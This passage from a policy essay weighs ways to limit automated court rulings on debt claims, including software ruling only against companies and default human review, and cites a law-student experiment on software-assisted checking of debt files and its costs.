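Another remedy would let software rule only against companies, or only in an individual's favour. An airline that owes 250 euros for a delayed flight could receive an automatic order to pay, since it has staff who read the post and know how to object. Software could also refuse a debt buyer's defective claim, but only a person could grant a valid one.

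The case for this asymmetry is that the machine's mistakes would fall on parties who are likely to challenge them. The law students who used the Los Angeles tool wrongly rejected about 9 per cent of claims that had no serious defect. If software refused sound claims that often, the companies would notice and appeal, whereas consumers who wrongly lose often don't notice or appeal.

The savings would be small, however, because most of the work is companies' claims against individuals, and most of those claims succeed. The rule also needs a sensible definition of a company, since the plumber may trade through one and has no more lawyers than his customer. A limit based on the number of claims filed each year would distinguish him from a debt buyer better than legal form does. Companies would rightly argue that they too have a right to a fair hearing, so they would need a quick way to get a judge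 to look at a refusal.

### A person for everyone who does not respond

Human review by default covers defendants who do not respond, whom the other two remedies miss. It is also the only one of the three that has been tested in a controlled experiment. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 real debt files each, with up to ten minutes per file. Half the students saw the software's recommendation on each requirement, with highlighted quotations from the file so they could check it.

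Students using the software judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it, and took roughly a quarter less time. Where the company had asked for too much money, students with the software caught 94 per cent of the errors and those without it caught 61 per cent, though the test included only 18 such errors. Students using the software caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided, so some automation bias remained. The study's conditions were more careful than those of a busy court, where staff have less than half as long per file.

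Checking files without software would take a modest amount of extra work. The researchers' assistants needed about 14 minutes per file, so 30,000 files would take about 7,000 hours, the work of four or five people, compared with 2,000 hours now.

A reviewer can find only what the file shows, so the quality of the review is limited by the rules on what creditors must file. In 2026 Virginia and Washington passed laws that require creditors to file documents such as the original contract or a recent statement, and courts to verify them, but Connecticut's experience suggests that such a duty achieves little without staff to carry it out.

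Creditors could pay for those staff. At $60 an hour, a 14-minute review costs $14, which a court could add to the fee for requesting a default judgment. The extra charge would deter few companies with a sound claim and a complete file, but a debt buyer that sues without its documents would lose the $14 each time a reviewer rejected its request.
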